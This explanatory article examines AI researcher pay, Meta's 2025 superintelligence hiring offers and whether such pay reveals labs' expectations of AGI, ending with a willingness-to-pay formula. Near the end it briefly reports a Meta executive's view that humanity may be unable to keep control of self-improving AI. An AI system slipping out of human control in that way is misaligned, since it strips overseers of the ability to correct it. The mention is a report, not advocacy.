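# What AI researcher pay reveals about labs' expectations of AGI

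## What are AI researchers paid, and why do some people see a forecast in it?

AI researchers develop the methods computers use to learn. They design new models and ways of training them, and run experiments to decide which ideas justify an expensive training run. About half of the AI researchers in the United States held university posts in 2001, but by 2019 more than two thirds worked in industry. The best known now work at frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general AI models.

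In the summer of 2025, Meta offered a few researchers packages that could top $100 million in the first year alone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Some observers reasoned that a company paying so much for one employee must expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon, and must expect the first company to reach it to keep most of the gain. Judging that reasoning requires knowing what researchers ordinarily earn and what such an offer contains.

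### The pay ladder

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives ballpark estimates of pay at three levels in *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026). A postdoc, a researcher on a short contract after the doctorate, earns about $50,000 a year. Most researchers at a frontier lab earn on the order of $1 million, and a star earns over $30 million, roughly 600 times as much as a postdoc. The sources for these estimates vary widely in quality. The postdoc figure comes from National Science Foundation data, the figure for ordinary lab researchers from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay figures, and the figure for stars from news reports. Because the figure for stars comes from the same sort of headlines that started the argument, it can't serve as an independent check on them.

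Mid-level pay is better documented. A company that hires a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa must report the salary to the federal government, which provides some data on firms that publish none. *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* (Shibu, 2026) used filings examined by Business Insider to report base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for OpenAI's research scientists and $210,000 to $460,000 for its research engineers. A third-party database page, *OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, lists 155 such records for 2025, with a median of $310,000 across all jobs. Base salaries at Meta look similar. Lutz (2025) reported up to $440,000 for research engineers, with stock and bonuses that can double or triple the total.

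Visa filings leave out stock and bonuses, though, and at OpenAI stock is worth more than salary. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reported an average of $1.5 million per employee, nearly five times the median salary in the visa records. That average covers all staff, and a few very large grants can raise it. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported in July 2025 that senior research scientists earned $3 million to $7 million a year in total, with some engineers above $10 million.

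The best source for the longer trend is *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which matched publication records to Census Bureau employment data for 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. In industry, a researcher at the 99th percentile earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In academia, earnings at the 99th percentile rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew fivefold. These earnings include vested stock and exercised options, but not unexercised options or capital gains, so the industry figure is probably too low. The sample covers anyone who publishes mainly in AI or a neighbouring field, so it extends far beyond the frontier labs.

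| Position | Annual pay | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI postdoc | about $50,000 | ballpark estimate | Epoch AI |
| University teacher, all subjects, average, 2021 | about $79,000 | salary, in 2015 dollars | federal statistics in Akcigit and colleagues |
| AI academic at the 99th percentile, 2021 | $392,000 | earnings, in 2015 dollars | Akcigit and colleagues |
| OpenAI research scientist | $245,000 to $685,000 | base salary only | Shibu |
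| Ordinary frontier-lab researcher | on the order of $1 million | ballpark estimate | Epoch AI |
| AI researcher in industry at the 99th percentile, 2021 | $1.94 million | earnings with vested stock, in 2015 dollars | Akcigit and colleagues |
| Senior research scientist, 2025 | $3 million to $7 million | whole package | TechSpot |
| Star at a frontier lab | over $30 million | estimate from news reports | Epoch AI |

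For comparison, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported median pay of $17.1 million for chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

### What a package contains

Base salary is a small part of a large offer. A signing bonus is a one-time cash payment for joining, which the employer may reclaim from an employee who leaves early. Most of the rest is usually equity, meaning pay in company ownership. Restricted stock units are promises to deliver shares on later dates. Options are rights to buy shares at a price the company sets when it grants them, so they make money only if the share price rises above that level. An employee with an option to buy a share at $10 gains $5 by using it when shares trade at $15, but has no reason to use it when they trade at $9.

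Equity comes with a vesting schedule, which means the employee earns it by staying, commonly for four years. The headline value of an offer, the total that newspapers report, can therefore be far from what the researcher receives. For example, a hypothetical offer might include $500,000 a year in salary, a $2 million signing bonus and $16 million in restricted stock that vests evenly over four years. Its headline value is $20 million over the four years. A researcher who leaves after one year receives $6.5 million. One who stays all four years receives $12 million if the share price halves just after they join and stays there.

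Meta employees can sell their shares on a stock exchange, but staff of a private company generally have to wait for a public listing or a tender offer, an arranged sale to investors or back to the company. Until then, the value of their shares depends on a price that a handful of investors agreed to in the last funding round.

An offer may also compensate a researcher for the unvested equity they give up by changing employers. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, Meta's offers included such compensation along with large cash bonuses. If someone gives up $30 million of unvested stock (again an invented figure) to accept $100 million, they gain $70 million by moving. The new employer still pays the full $100 million, but part of it reflects what the old employer's shares had come to be worth.

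### High pay before the present boom

Companies were bidding for AI researchers well before anyone offered $100 million. In 2013 Google bought a startup that had grown out of Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto, and Hinton joined Google with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Three years later OpenAI, then a nonprofit whose tax filings were public, paid one top researcher over $1.9 million. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million*, which took the figure from a New York Times report on the filing, added that Ian Goodfellow, another well-known researcher, received more than $800,000 for part of the year. OpenAI spent $11 million in its first year, over $7 million of it on salaries and benefits, so one researcher's $1.9 million was roughly a quarter of the wage bill.

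Ordinary technical staff earned unremarkable salaries. Ellis' *Openai, INC. — H-1B Visa Sponsorship Data* lists nine filings from 2016 and 2017, with a median salary of $120,000. The star of 2016 earned about sixteen times that. The comparison is crude because it sets one person's total pay against other people's base salaries, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 also has stars earning "over ten times" as much as most of their colleagues. On these numbers, the relative gap was already large ten years ago, and the biggest change since then is that pay has risen at every level.

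The 2016 case is weaker evidence against reading pay as a forecast than it first appears. OpenAI's founders had human-level AI in mind from the start, so someone who favours the AGI reading could call the $1.9 million an early instance of the same bet. The record for industry as a whole is harder to explain that way. Akcigit and colleagues place the sharp rise in top pay in the early 2010s, around when AlexNet, an image-recognition program by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, won a 2012 contest by a wide margin. Large labelled datasets, fast chips and better algorithms were all available by then, and firms with data and computing power could expect more from each good researcher. Over the two decades, the gap between top industry pay and top academic pay grew by 400 percent in AI, against 75 percent for scientists in general. By 2021, the last year of the data and the year before ChatGPT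 appeared, firms had more than tripled top pay, largely for people who worked on recognising images, translating text and ranking content.

The same data show little about the very highest earners. The sample included about 18,000 AI researchers in industry from 2011 to 2021, so about 180 people were above the 99th percentile, and Census Bureau disclosure rules prevent the release of statistics on very small groups. A few of those people may have earned far more than $1.94 million. So some researchers were paid in the low millions when AGI was not widely expected, but the increase from there to $100 million still needs an explanation.

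### The claim that pay reveals a forecast

AGI here means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A timeline is a person's or company's estimate of when AGI will arrive, and a short timeline puts it a few years away. A contest is winner-take-all if the leader gets most of the gains and close rivals get little.

The term AGI has more than one definition. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, in which AGI meant AI that can create $100 billion in profits. A company could expect AGI in that sense and be expecting only a very successful product. When an executive professes a belief in AGI, the conclusions we can draw from the company's pay depend on which definition the executive is using.

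The strongest version of the claim is that pay is better evidence of what labs expect than what their executives say. Executives have reasons to exaggerate about AGI, because the talk attracts investors and recruits, whereas high pay costs the labs money. The people who approve the offers have also seen unreleased models and internal results, and they could hire several very good researchers for the price of one star. If they still pay $100 million for that one person, the argument goes, they must think that slightly improving their chances is worth that much. That would make sense if the prize were as large as AGI, close enough for this year's hiring to affect who gets there first, and worth little to whoever came second.

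David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, is the closest this view has to a named proponent. According to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's David Cahn on the AI talent arms race* (2025), a summary of a June 2025 interview, he saw the offers as a "revealed preference", the economists' term for a preference inferred from what people choose. On that account, the largest technology companies pay any price for talent because they genuinely believe they must win the race to AGI. Fifty researchers at $100 million each cost $5 billion, which is tolerable if the prize is AGI. His essay for Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, also attributes the pay to the size of the "perceived AI prize", which pushes the price of any bottleneck to "staggering levels".

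But Cahn defends only part of the claim. In the interview he left open whether the companies' belief was well calibrated or a product of arms-race psychology, and he noted that once one company sets a price, the others have to respond. He leaned against the claim on timing, reading a recent essay about a "gentle singularity" by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a move away from the story that AGI was imminent. Cahn thus describes a large prize and a contest that no company can risk losing, but he gives no date for AGI.

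In the memo announcing the leaders of Meta's new lab, quoted by Fortune (2025), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every area, "is coming into sight" and that he was "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way." This is the most direct link between the offers and a belief about timing. But he wrote the memo during a recruiting drive, and pay was supposed to be better evidence than that kind of talk. A company may also badly want to lead in a market where the runner-up does well.

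It helps to take the claim apart, since each part can fail while the others stand.

- *The lab expects AGI.* It might instead expect ordinary products that earn a great deal. It might also think AGI unlikely but so valuable that a small chance justifies the bet, because a purchase reflects the size of the prize as well as the odds.
- *The lab expects it soon.* A company that expected AGI in 2045 would have reason to fund research, but much less reason to pay a premium this year for someone who may leave the next.
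- *The lab expects a winner-take-all outcome.* If several companies will share the gain, arriving a few months ahead of the others is worth far less, and so is the researcher who makes that possible.

Even a perfect reading of the pay would show only what the lab believes, and the lab could be wrong. Its belief is useful to a forecaster to the extent that the lab knows something outsiders do not. Cahn himself distinguishes what labs believe from whether they are right. In a collection of his remarks that Buteau compiled, he warns against the "delusion" that everyone will get rich quickly "because AGI is coming tomorrow".

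### Rival explanations

Other explanations of the same offers do not require a forecast of AGI, though they do not rule one out. Superstar economics holds that a small edge in ability can be worth an enormous sum when one person's work reaches a very large market, and Epoch AI applies this argument to models with almost a billion users. The companies making the offers are also very rich. Avi Goldfarb, a professor at the University of Toronto's business school, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that $100 million could be reasonable for a star at a company like Meta, whose 2024 profit of $62.4 billion was more than six hundred times that amount. Competition can drive pay up because each firm must match the others' bids, even if all of them would prefer to pay less. In defensive hiring, a lab pays partly to keep a rival from getting the researcher, or the results of expensive experiments that the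 researcher remembers. During an investment boom, a company can also pay in shares at a price set by optimistic investors, which makes a very large offer feel cheap to the company. Investors on the Latent Space podcast counted "compensation spirals" among the overheated parts of the AI market.

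## What did Meta offer in 2025, and what came of it?

Meta made its offers about two months after its Llama 4 model disappointed. The company had done well in 2023 and 2024 with earlier versions of Llama, a family of models that anyone could download and adapt. It released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Goldman (2025) wrote in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* that the model was received as a flop. Critics thought Meta had rushed the release, had perhaps inflated the model's test scores, and was losing ground to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that also gives its models away.

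Meta was losing researchers too. Three had left a year earlier to found a startup, and the engineer Boris Cherny had gone to Anthropic, where he created the coding tool Claude Code. Zuckerberg had already tried to solve this problem with money. Fortune (2024), citing The Information, reported that he was writing personally to researchers at Google DeepMind and offering very high pay. Meta used the same method in the summer of 2025, at least a year later, and changed only the size of the offers.

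### From a phone call to a new lab

In April 2025 Zuckerberg sent a WhatsApp message to Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of Scale AI, a company that prepares labelled data that labs use to train their models. They spoke for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg e virou peça-chave* (2026) took these details from a podcast where both men told the story. Wang wanted a small team of exceptional people with the freedom to rebuild Meta's work.

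In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, and Wang moved to Meta to run its AI work. That sum was not his pay. According to Exame, the deal put money into Scale and let existing shareholders cash out. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had used similar arrangements to hire the leaders of startups without buying the companies, which makes it harder for antitrust regulators to intervene. Wang was a founder who could recruit and manage, but he had never led the training of a frontier model, so the largest deal of the episode is weak evidence of what Meta thought a researcher was worth.

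Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs on June 30. It combined Meta's existing AI teams with a new lab that would build the next generation of models. Goldman (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that Zuckerberg's memo named 11 researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, joined to lead products and applied research. So did Daniel Gross, who had been running the startup Safe Superintelligence. Zuckerberg agreed to acquire their venture capital firm before hiring them, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

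According to the same article, the lab hired at least 16 scientists and engineers, ten of them from OpenAI. One was Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, who became the lab's chief scientist. Apple lost Ruoming Pang, the head of its foundation-model team, and several others. Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says he made house calls and sometimes brought homemade soup.

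### How good is the evidence for the offers?

Meta declined to comment on what it paid individual recruits, so the public figures come mostly from rivals and newspaper reports. These figures vary a lot in quality.

The $100 million figure became famous on June 17, 2025, when Sam Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses that high and even larger annual pay. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025) quoted him as adding that "none of our best people" had accepted so far. Altman was well placed to hear about the offers, but he also had a reason to quote a high number, because refusing larger offers made his staff look more loyal. Within two weeks, Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* that Meta had hired four OpenAI researchers, which cast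 doubt on his claim about refusals. Sternlicht (2025) concluded in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort* that Altman appeared to be at least partly wrong.

Two people with direct knowledge disputed Altman's claim about the bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, called the story of his $100 million bonus "fake news" (Gerut, 2025, *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta*). Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told a company-wide meeting that Altman was "being dishonest". Shibu (2025), in *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*, took the remark from The Verge, which had obtained an account of the meeting.

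However, The Decoder's *Meta CTO confirms massive offers for top AI executives* (2025) summarised Bosworth as saying that Meta was making some very large offers, but only to a small group of leaders. He had a reason to make them sound rare, since nearly everyone in his audience was earning an ordinary Meta salary. Even so, an admission from Meta's own management is the firmest evidence that the company was paying a few people extraordinary sums.

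Altman and Bosworth may have disagreed mainly about the word "bonus". The technology commentator Siegler thought that $100 million every year would be too much even for a trillion-dollar company, and that Altman probably meant a bonus and a year's pay totaling more than $100 million. This would fit Wired's report that the largest packages reached $300 million over four years, with $100 million or more in the first. Beyer's denial also fits, because it concerned a signing bonus, not his total pay. But *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* noted that none of the ten recruits from OpenAI had received an offer of $300 million. It also noted that Wired gave no source for the first-year figure, so the reports may agree because they repeat one another.

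Reports about named people are easier to assess. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left the University of Washington and worked at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) repeated those terms. If they are right, the later years average at least $50 million each. According to Lutz (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, Bloomberg reported a package of more than $200 million over several years for Pang. That fits a separate description of his pay as "tens of millions of dollars per year". Neither account mentions a specific denial, but Duffy wrote in *Meta is shelling out big bucks to get ahead in AI* that Zuckerberg had disputed some of the reported figures.

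The largest reported offer is also some of the weakest evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the reports "inaccurate and ridiculous", though Axios quoted no alternative figure from him. Tulloch turned down the offer but joined Meta a few months later, possibly on quite different terms.

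The table runs roughly from the best-attested report to the worst.

| Recipient | Reported terms | Where the claim comes from | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group of leaders | very high offers, no figure | Bosworth, in The Decoder | none |
| Matt Deitke | $250 million over four years, up to $100 million in the first | New York Times, in Axios | no specific denial |
| Ruoming Pang | over $200 million over several years | Bloomberg, in Lutz | no specific denial |
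| Unnamed researchers | up to $300 million over four years | Wired, in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* | no source for the first-year figure |
| Andrew Tulloch | up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | Wall Street Journal, in Axios | Meta rejected the reports |
| OpenAI staff | signing bonuses of $100 million | Altman, in Bloomberg Law | Beyer and Bosworth denied it |

It is reasonable to believe that Meta promised a handful of people more than $50 million a year. There is much less evidence for arguments about AGI that depend on the $1.5 billion figure, or on dozens of researchers having received $100 million each.

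The reports also conflict about how Meta structured the pay. Axios described packages weighted towards stock options, which could lose most of their value if Meta's share price fell. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* described pay that recipients could turn into cash quickly, and Lutz mentioned stock that often vested immediately. If the second description is more accurate, Meta committed itself more firmly than a company that hands out options over four years, and the offers would be better evidence of conviction about something.

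### What Zuckerberg said he was buying

In the June memo Zuckerberg described his aim as "personal superintelligence for everyone". He thought Meta was "uniquely positioned" to deliver it, partly because it was building data centres with more computing power than smaller labs could afford. In a letter published a month later, he suggested that the rest of the decade would probably decide the technology's path. He was more specific in a July interview with The Information, where he spoke of acting as if superintelligence could be ready in two to three years. On Meta's second-quarter earnings call he said that the more aggressive assumptions about timing had proved the most accurate. These remarks are better evidence than the pay that he expected superintelligence soon, though he may have been preparing for an early date without quite expecting it.

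He also promised recruits more computing power per researcher than any other lab, which helps explain why he wanted a few very highly paid people. The team that builds Meta's core models has stayed under 200 people, and closer to 100, according to Exame. The number of chips a lab owns is more or less fixed in the short run, so every extra researcher leaves fewer for the others. If chips are the scarce resource, it makes sense to give them to the people with the best ideas and to pay those people heavily. This reasoning applies whether the lab is building AGI or a better chatbot.

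Another difficulty is that "superintelligence" has no agreed definition, as Goldman noted, and Meta has used the word loosely. Meta's main product under its personal superintelligence strategy is Muse, which Dünya's *Zuckerberg’in peşinden koştuğu yapay zekâ yıldızı Meta’dan ayrılıyor* described as an assistant that sends emails, books travel and does the user's shopping. Soon after he arrived, Friedman wrote that his job was "to make amazing AI products that billions of people love to use."

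Zuckerberg may well have been sincere about the larger ambition. But a company could pursue everything Friedman described, and call it superintelligence, without expecting a machine that outdoes people at nearly everything. Taking the memo or the interview as proof of a short timeline to AGI requires assuming that Zuckerberg meant "superintelligence" in that stronger sense.

### Catching up and protecting the business

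The timing of the offers fits a simpler motive, which is that Meta wanted to recover from the failure of Llama 4. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told CNN that a company can own hundreds of thousands of chips and still fail without the right team. "That's the Llama 4 lesson," he said. Infobae's *Quién es Alexandr Wang, el joven prodigio de IA en Meta* (2026), which relays a profile in the Financial Times, likewise attributes the overhaul to a disappointing model. If a new belief about AGI had set off the spending, we might expect some event in the spring of 2025 to have shortened Zuckerberg's timeline, but the event these accounts describe is a product failure.

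Meta's offers could still reflect an expectation of AGI. Someone who thought superintelligence was a few years away would be more alarmed by Llama 4's failure and would pay more to recover from it. So the failure explains why Meta acted in 2025, but it doesn't show how much of the pay was due to a belief that superintelligence was close.

Meta's offers were probably high partly because of its reputation. In early 2025 the company laid off about 3,600 people, roughly 5 percent of its workforce, after Zuckerberg announced that he would remove low performers faster. One researcher told Fortune (2025) that he had heard about the huge offers but that people didn't trust Meta after those layoffs. Researchers who distrust an employer will want more money to join it, and more still if its last model flopped. An investor quoted by Goldman had heard of three cases in which Meta made offers but lost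 the candidates to OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two companies could presumably hire equally good people for less, and their lower pay wouldn't mean that they expected AGI later than Meta did.

Meta's existing business gave it the money and a motive to make these offers. Advertising brought in more than $40 billion a quarter, by Goldman's account. Duffy also described Zuckerberg's wish to have a platform of his own. Apple and Google supply the operating systems for mobile phones, so Meta has to follow their rules and pay their app store fees. If people start to reach the internet through AI assistants, the owner of the leading assistant could have similar power over Meta. Meta would have reason to pay to avoid that if it expected assistants to become popular, even if it didn't expect AGI.

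A reasonable objection to this account is that if Meta's spending made little commercial sense, a larger belief would have to explain it. In July 2025 the analyst Minda Smiley questioned how the superintelligence effort fitted Meta's broader business at all, and noted that competing directly with OpenAI was proving difficult and costing billions. Unlike Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Meta had no cloud business that could rent out its data centres.

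But the pay was a small part of Meta's planned spending for 2025, which was $66 billion to $72 billion, mostly on infrastructure. A $100 million package is about 0.15 percent of that budget. *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M* argued that the packages made sense given those costs and the potential return on the models. A manager who has already committed $66 billion doesn't need a view about AGI to spend a little more on the people who will use the equipment. So the question is whether the data centres, rather than the pay, reflect a belief in AGI.

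### Whose belief was it?

Luria placed Zuckerberg among Silicon Valley's "AI maximalists," who think the technology will change everything about how we live and work. Zack Kass, a consultant and former OpenAI employee, offered a more personal explanation, saying that if Zuckerberg could build superintelligence that cures cancer, he would no longer need to present Facebook groups as his legacy. Both were describing Zuckerberg himself, and at Meta his beliefs are probably the ones to examine.

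Most of Zuckerberg's Meta shares carry ten votes each, while the shares ordinary investors buy carry one, so he controls a majority of the votes although he owns a much smaller part of the company. Lutz put Zuckerberg's fortune at $256 billion, and Shibu put Meta's market value at over $1.8 trillion. Even if his whole fortune were Meta stock, Zuckerberg would own about a seventh of the company. Other shareholders therefore bear at least $85 million of the cost of a $100 million package, and they can't outvote him.

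At most large companies, a chief executive who wanted to spend billions on a few researchers would have to satisfy directors whom outside shareholders can replace. Their approval would show that several people with different information found the plan sensible. Zuckerberg doesn't need that approval, so his offers are evidence of what he wanted, and treating them as "Meta's forecast" counts one person's opinion as if it were many people's.

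Opinion inside the company was divided. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist at the time and the founder of its research lab FAIR, had publicly doubted that large language models would ever reach human-level intelligence. Meta made the offers anyway, even though he was arguably its most distinguished AI researcher. Zuckerberg's previous bet on a similar scale, on virtual worlds he called the metaverse, had also failed.

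Founder control strengthens the inference in one respect. A hired chief executive might overpay for researchers because investors expect it, or because the money belongs to someone else. Zuckerberg can ignore investors more easily, and because he owns about a seventh of Meta, his share of a $100 million package is about $14 million. So the offers are decent evidence that he personally thought the lab was very important, though their size doesn't show how soon he expected superintelligence.

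Zuckerberg also had less of the inside knowledge that lab leaders are supposed to have. In June 2025 Meta's latest model, Llama 4, was behind those of the leading labs, so he had less to go on from his own lab than Altman did, though he may have learned something from the people he interviewed. If the offers were based on secret information about how close AGI was, it's strange that the highest ones came from a company that was behind.

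### What the money produced

The first results were poor. At least three researchers resigned within two months of the lab's founding, according to Gizmodo, which cited Wired and Business Insider. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI organisation but spared the small group of highly paid recruits building the new models. LeCun left around the end of the year to start his own company.

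Pressure on Wang was also growing. Late in 2025 he reported on the project's progress in a document that, according to the Financial Times profile, contained hardly any detail. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) also records the remark. Her warning is useful evidence because she made it inside the company, where she had no recruits to impress. A finance chief would be expected to speak of financial damage, but her warning shows that the project was a serious risk even for Meta. The first models released under Wang then trailed those of rivals, according to Exame's *Novo CEO da Meta?* (2026).

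Meta's AI products did better in the autumn of 2026. Its Muse assistant, launched in September, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's and Google's app stores. On October 12 the company released Muse Wonder, a model for office tasks and building software that it described as one of its two most capable so far, and Meta's share price rose. By then, people close to the company's AI work were telling the Financial Times that Wang might one day succeed Zuckerberg.

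If the aim was to recover from Llama 4, the hiring seems to have helped, although Meta was also spending enormous sums on chips and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the new hires. This success is almost no evidence of what Meta believed about AGI, because the company would have wanted a popular assistant and a competitive model whether it was pursuing AGI, defending its advertising income or embarrassed by Llama 4.

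Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported in September 2026 that Tulloch was leaving and had put off his departure until Muse came out. He had been back for about eleven months, so whatever terms he accepted did not keep him for a full year. Meta was still recruiting, though, and Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reported the arrival of Metz, another prominent researcher, that August.

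Two counts of Meta's wider research staff appear to contradict each other. People in AI, which analyses LinkedIn profiles, counted 778 research scientists joining Meta and 785 leaving in the twelve months before August 2026, according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Fortune (2026), using data from the firm Zeki, reported that Meta hired three people for every one who left in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

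The counts cover different periods and job categories, which may explain much of the gap. Zeki's figure includes advanced engineers as well as researchers, and more people may have left Meta in 2026. The People in AI figures depend on self-reported profiles and keyword searches, so a net change of seven is well within the likely error. In both counts, Meta did worse than Anthropic at adding researchers, despite its famous offers.

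The 785 departures do not show that the star hires failed. The essay gives Meta's annual loss rate as about 19 percent, which implies a pool of roughly 4,100 research scientists. The core model team has perhaps 100 to 200 people, and even fewer recruits had publicised pay packages, so the departures could include all of those recruits or none of them.

Meta's leadership made its clearest recent statement about superintelligence in November 2026, when Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI systems that improved themselves without restriction, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Sfrijan (2026), in *Șeful AI de la Meta, despre viitorul omenirii*, reported that he was responding to Anthropic's claim that one of its mathematicians had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from its model Claude.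 Wang evidently takes superintelligence seriously now, but he gave no date for it, and he was reacting to news that nobody had in June 2025, when Meta was deciding what to offer.

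## What would a lab have to believe to pay $100 million for one researcher?

Wang's remarks in November 2026 can't show what Meta believed when it made its offers in the summer of 2025, and Zuckerberg made his own statements that summer during a recruiting drive. Anyone who wants better evidence has to infer Meta's beliefs from its offers. Cahn calls this revealed preference, a term from economics that was first applied to much simpler choices than hiring a researcher.

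### From choices to beliefs

Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. An economist uses what a shopper buys at various prices and incomes to work out what the shopper would buy at other prices. Someone who could afford either tea or coffee and buys tea presumably prefers tea. The shopper's beliefs hardly matter, because the shopper knows what is in the packet. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, observed that the term "revealed preference" has a clear meaning in cases like this, where people know what each choice will bring them.

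A lab that hires a researcher does not know what it will get. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage treated uncertain choices like this as bets. Suppose someone can have $100 if it rains tomorrow or $100 if a fair coin lands heads. If they pick the rain, they must think the chance of rain is at least 50 percent, and an observer can narrow the figure down by varying the comparison bet. Savage proved that a person whose choices are consistent in certain ways behaves as if they had a probability for every outcome and a value for every payoff. As Manski points out, a person can meet Savage's conditions and still have inaccurate probabilities.

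The rain bet works because $100 is worth as much in wet weather as in dry. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives an example where that assumption fails. A paralysed man may or may not recover, and his wife puts the chance at 10 percent. She would value extra money more if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If a dollar would then be worth three times as much to her, she would pay up to $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if he recovers. An observer who ignored this difference would conclude that she put his chances at 25 percent. Savage admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious", but he was willing to accept it until someone found a better method.

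Something similar could happen with AGI. A founder who thought AGI would make every other business worthless might value a dollar in that world far more than a dollar today, and would bid high even if he thought AGI was unlikely, while one who expected AGI to make goods so cheap that money hardly mattered would bid low even if he was confident it was coming. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who push up the price of AI shares by buying them as insurance against a sudden AI takeoff that would reduce what they can consume. AI agents wrote everything in the paper except its preface, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence. But if investors do behave this way, a high price is a poor guide to how likely they think a takeoff is.

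Manski was more concerned with a simpler problem, that different mixes of wants and beliefs can lead to the same choice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists took this as a sign that people care about fairness. Manski worked out what six kinds of proposer would offer, combining two motives (one selfish, one fair) with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six offer exactly half. A selfish player who expects the other to refuse small offers can make the same offer as a fair-minded one.

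The same difficulty arises with companies. Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, analysed two firms that each choose a high or a low price without knowing what the other will do. An economist can observe how often a firm chooses the low price in given market conditions. This gives one equation with three unknowns: the firm's belief about its rival, and the extra profit from a high price against each of the rival's two possible choices. With revenue and cost data, the economist could calculate the two profit figures and then solve for the belief. Without such data, infinitely many combinations of belief and profits fit the firm's observed choices. Economists call this an identification problem, because collecting more observations of the same kind doesn't solve it.

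Aguirregabiria also notes that a firm's behaviour can reveal a belief only if the belief affects that behaviour. If Meta would have offered a researcher $100 million whether or not it expected AGI, we can't infer from the offer whether it did.

### A formula for an offer

A lab's willingness to pay is the most it would rationally offer for a researcher, given its beliefs. In simplified form it is:

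W = R + (p × d × V × c)

- *W* is the lab's willingness to pay.
- *R* is the ordinary profit the researcher adds, in today's money, through better products, more advertising or lower costs.
- *p* is the probability the lab gives to AGI arriving in the period it is planning for.
- *d* is the discount factor, meaning the value today of a dollar that the lab would receive when AGI arrives. It shrinks as the date moves further away.
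- *V* is how much more the lab would gain by winning the race to AGI than by losing it.
- *c* is the change in the lab's chance of winning that comes from having this researcher, including any harm to a rival that loses them.

The terms in brackets are multiplied together, so if any of them is close to zero, the AGI part of the offer is too. Even a brilliant researcher adds nothing to this part if AGI never comes, and very little if the runner-up does almost as well as the winner. The formula leaves some things out, such as the possibility that the researcher makes AGI arrive sooner.

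People who read the offers as a forecast assume the bracketed terms account for most of the money. Under the superstar explanation, R can account for all of it. A real hire probably adds to both R and the bracketed terms.

### The $100 million example

Suppose, for illustration, that a company is worth $1.5 trillion and its managers think AGI has no chance of arriving, so p is zero. To cover the pay, the researcher has to add $100 million in ordinary profit, which is 0.0067 percent of the company's value. A one percent move in the share price changes that value by $15 billion, or 150 times the researcher's pay.

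Suppose instead that the researcher will add nothing to ordinary profit. The managers put the chance of AGI at 10 percent and the value of winning at $10 trillion. They use a discount factor of 0.8, equivalent to waiting a little over two years at 10 percent a year. Multiplying the three gives $800 billion, and $100 million is 1/8,000 of that, or 0.0125 percent. The offer therefore breaks even if the researcher raises the lab's chance of winning by 0.0125 percentage points, for example from 20 percent to 20.0125 percent.

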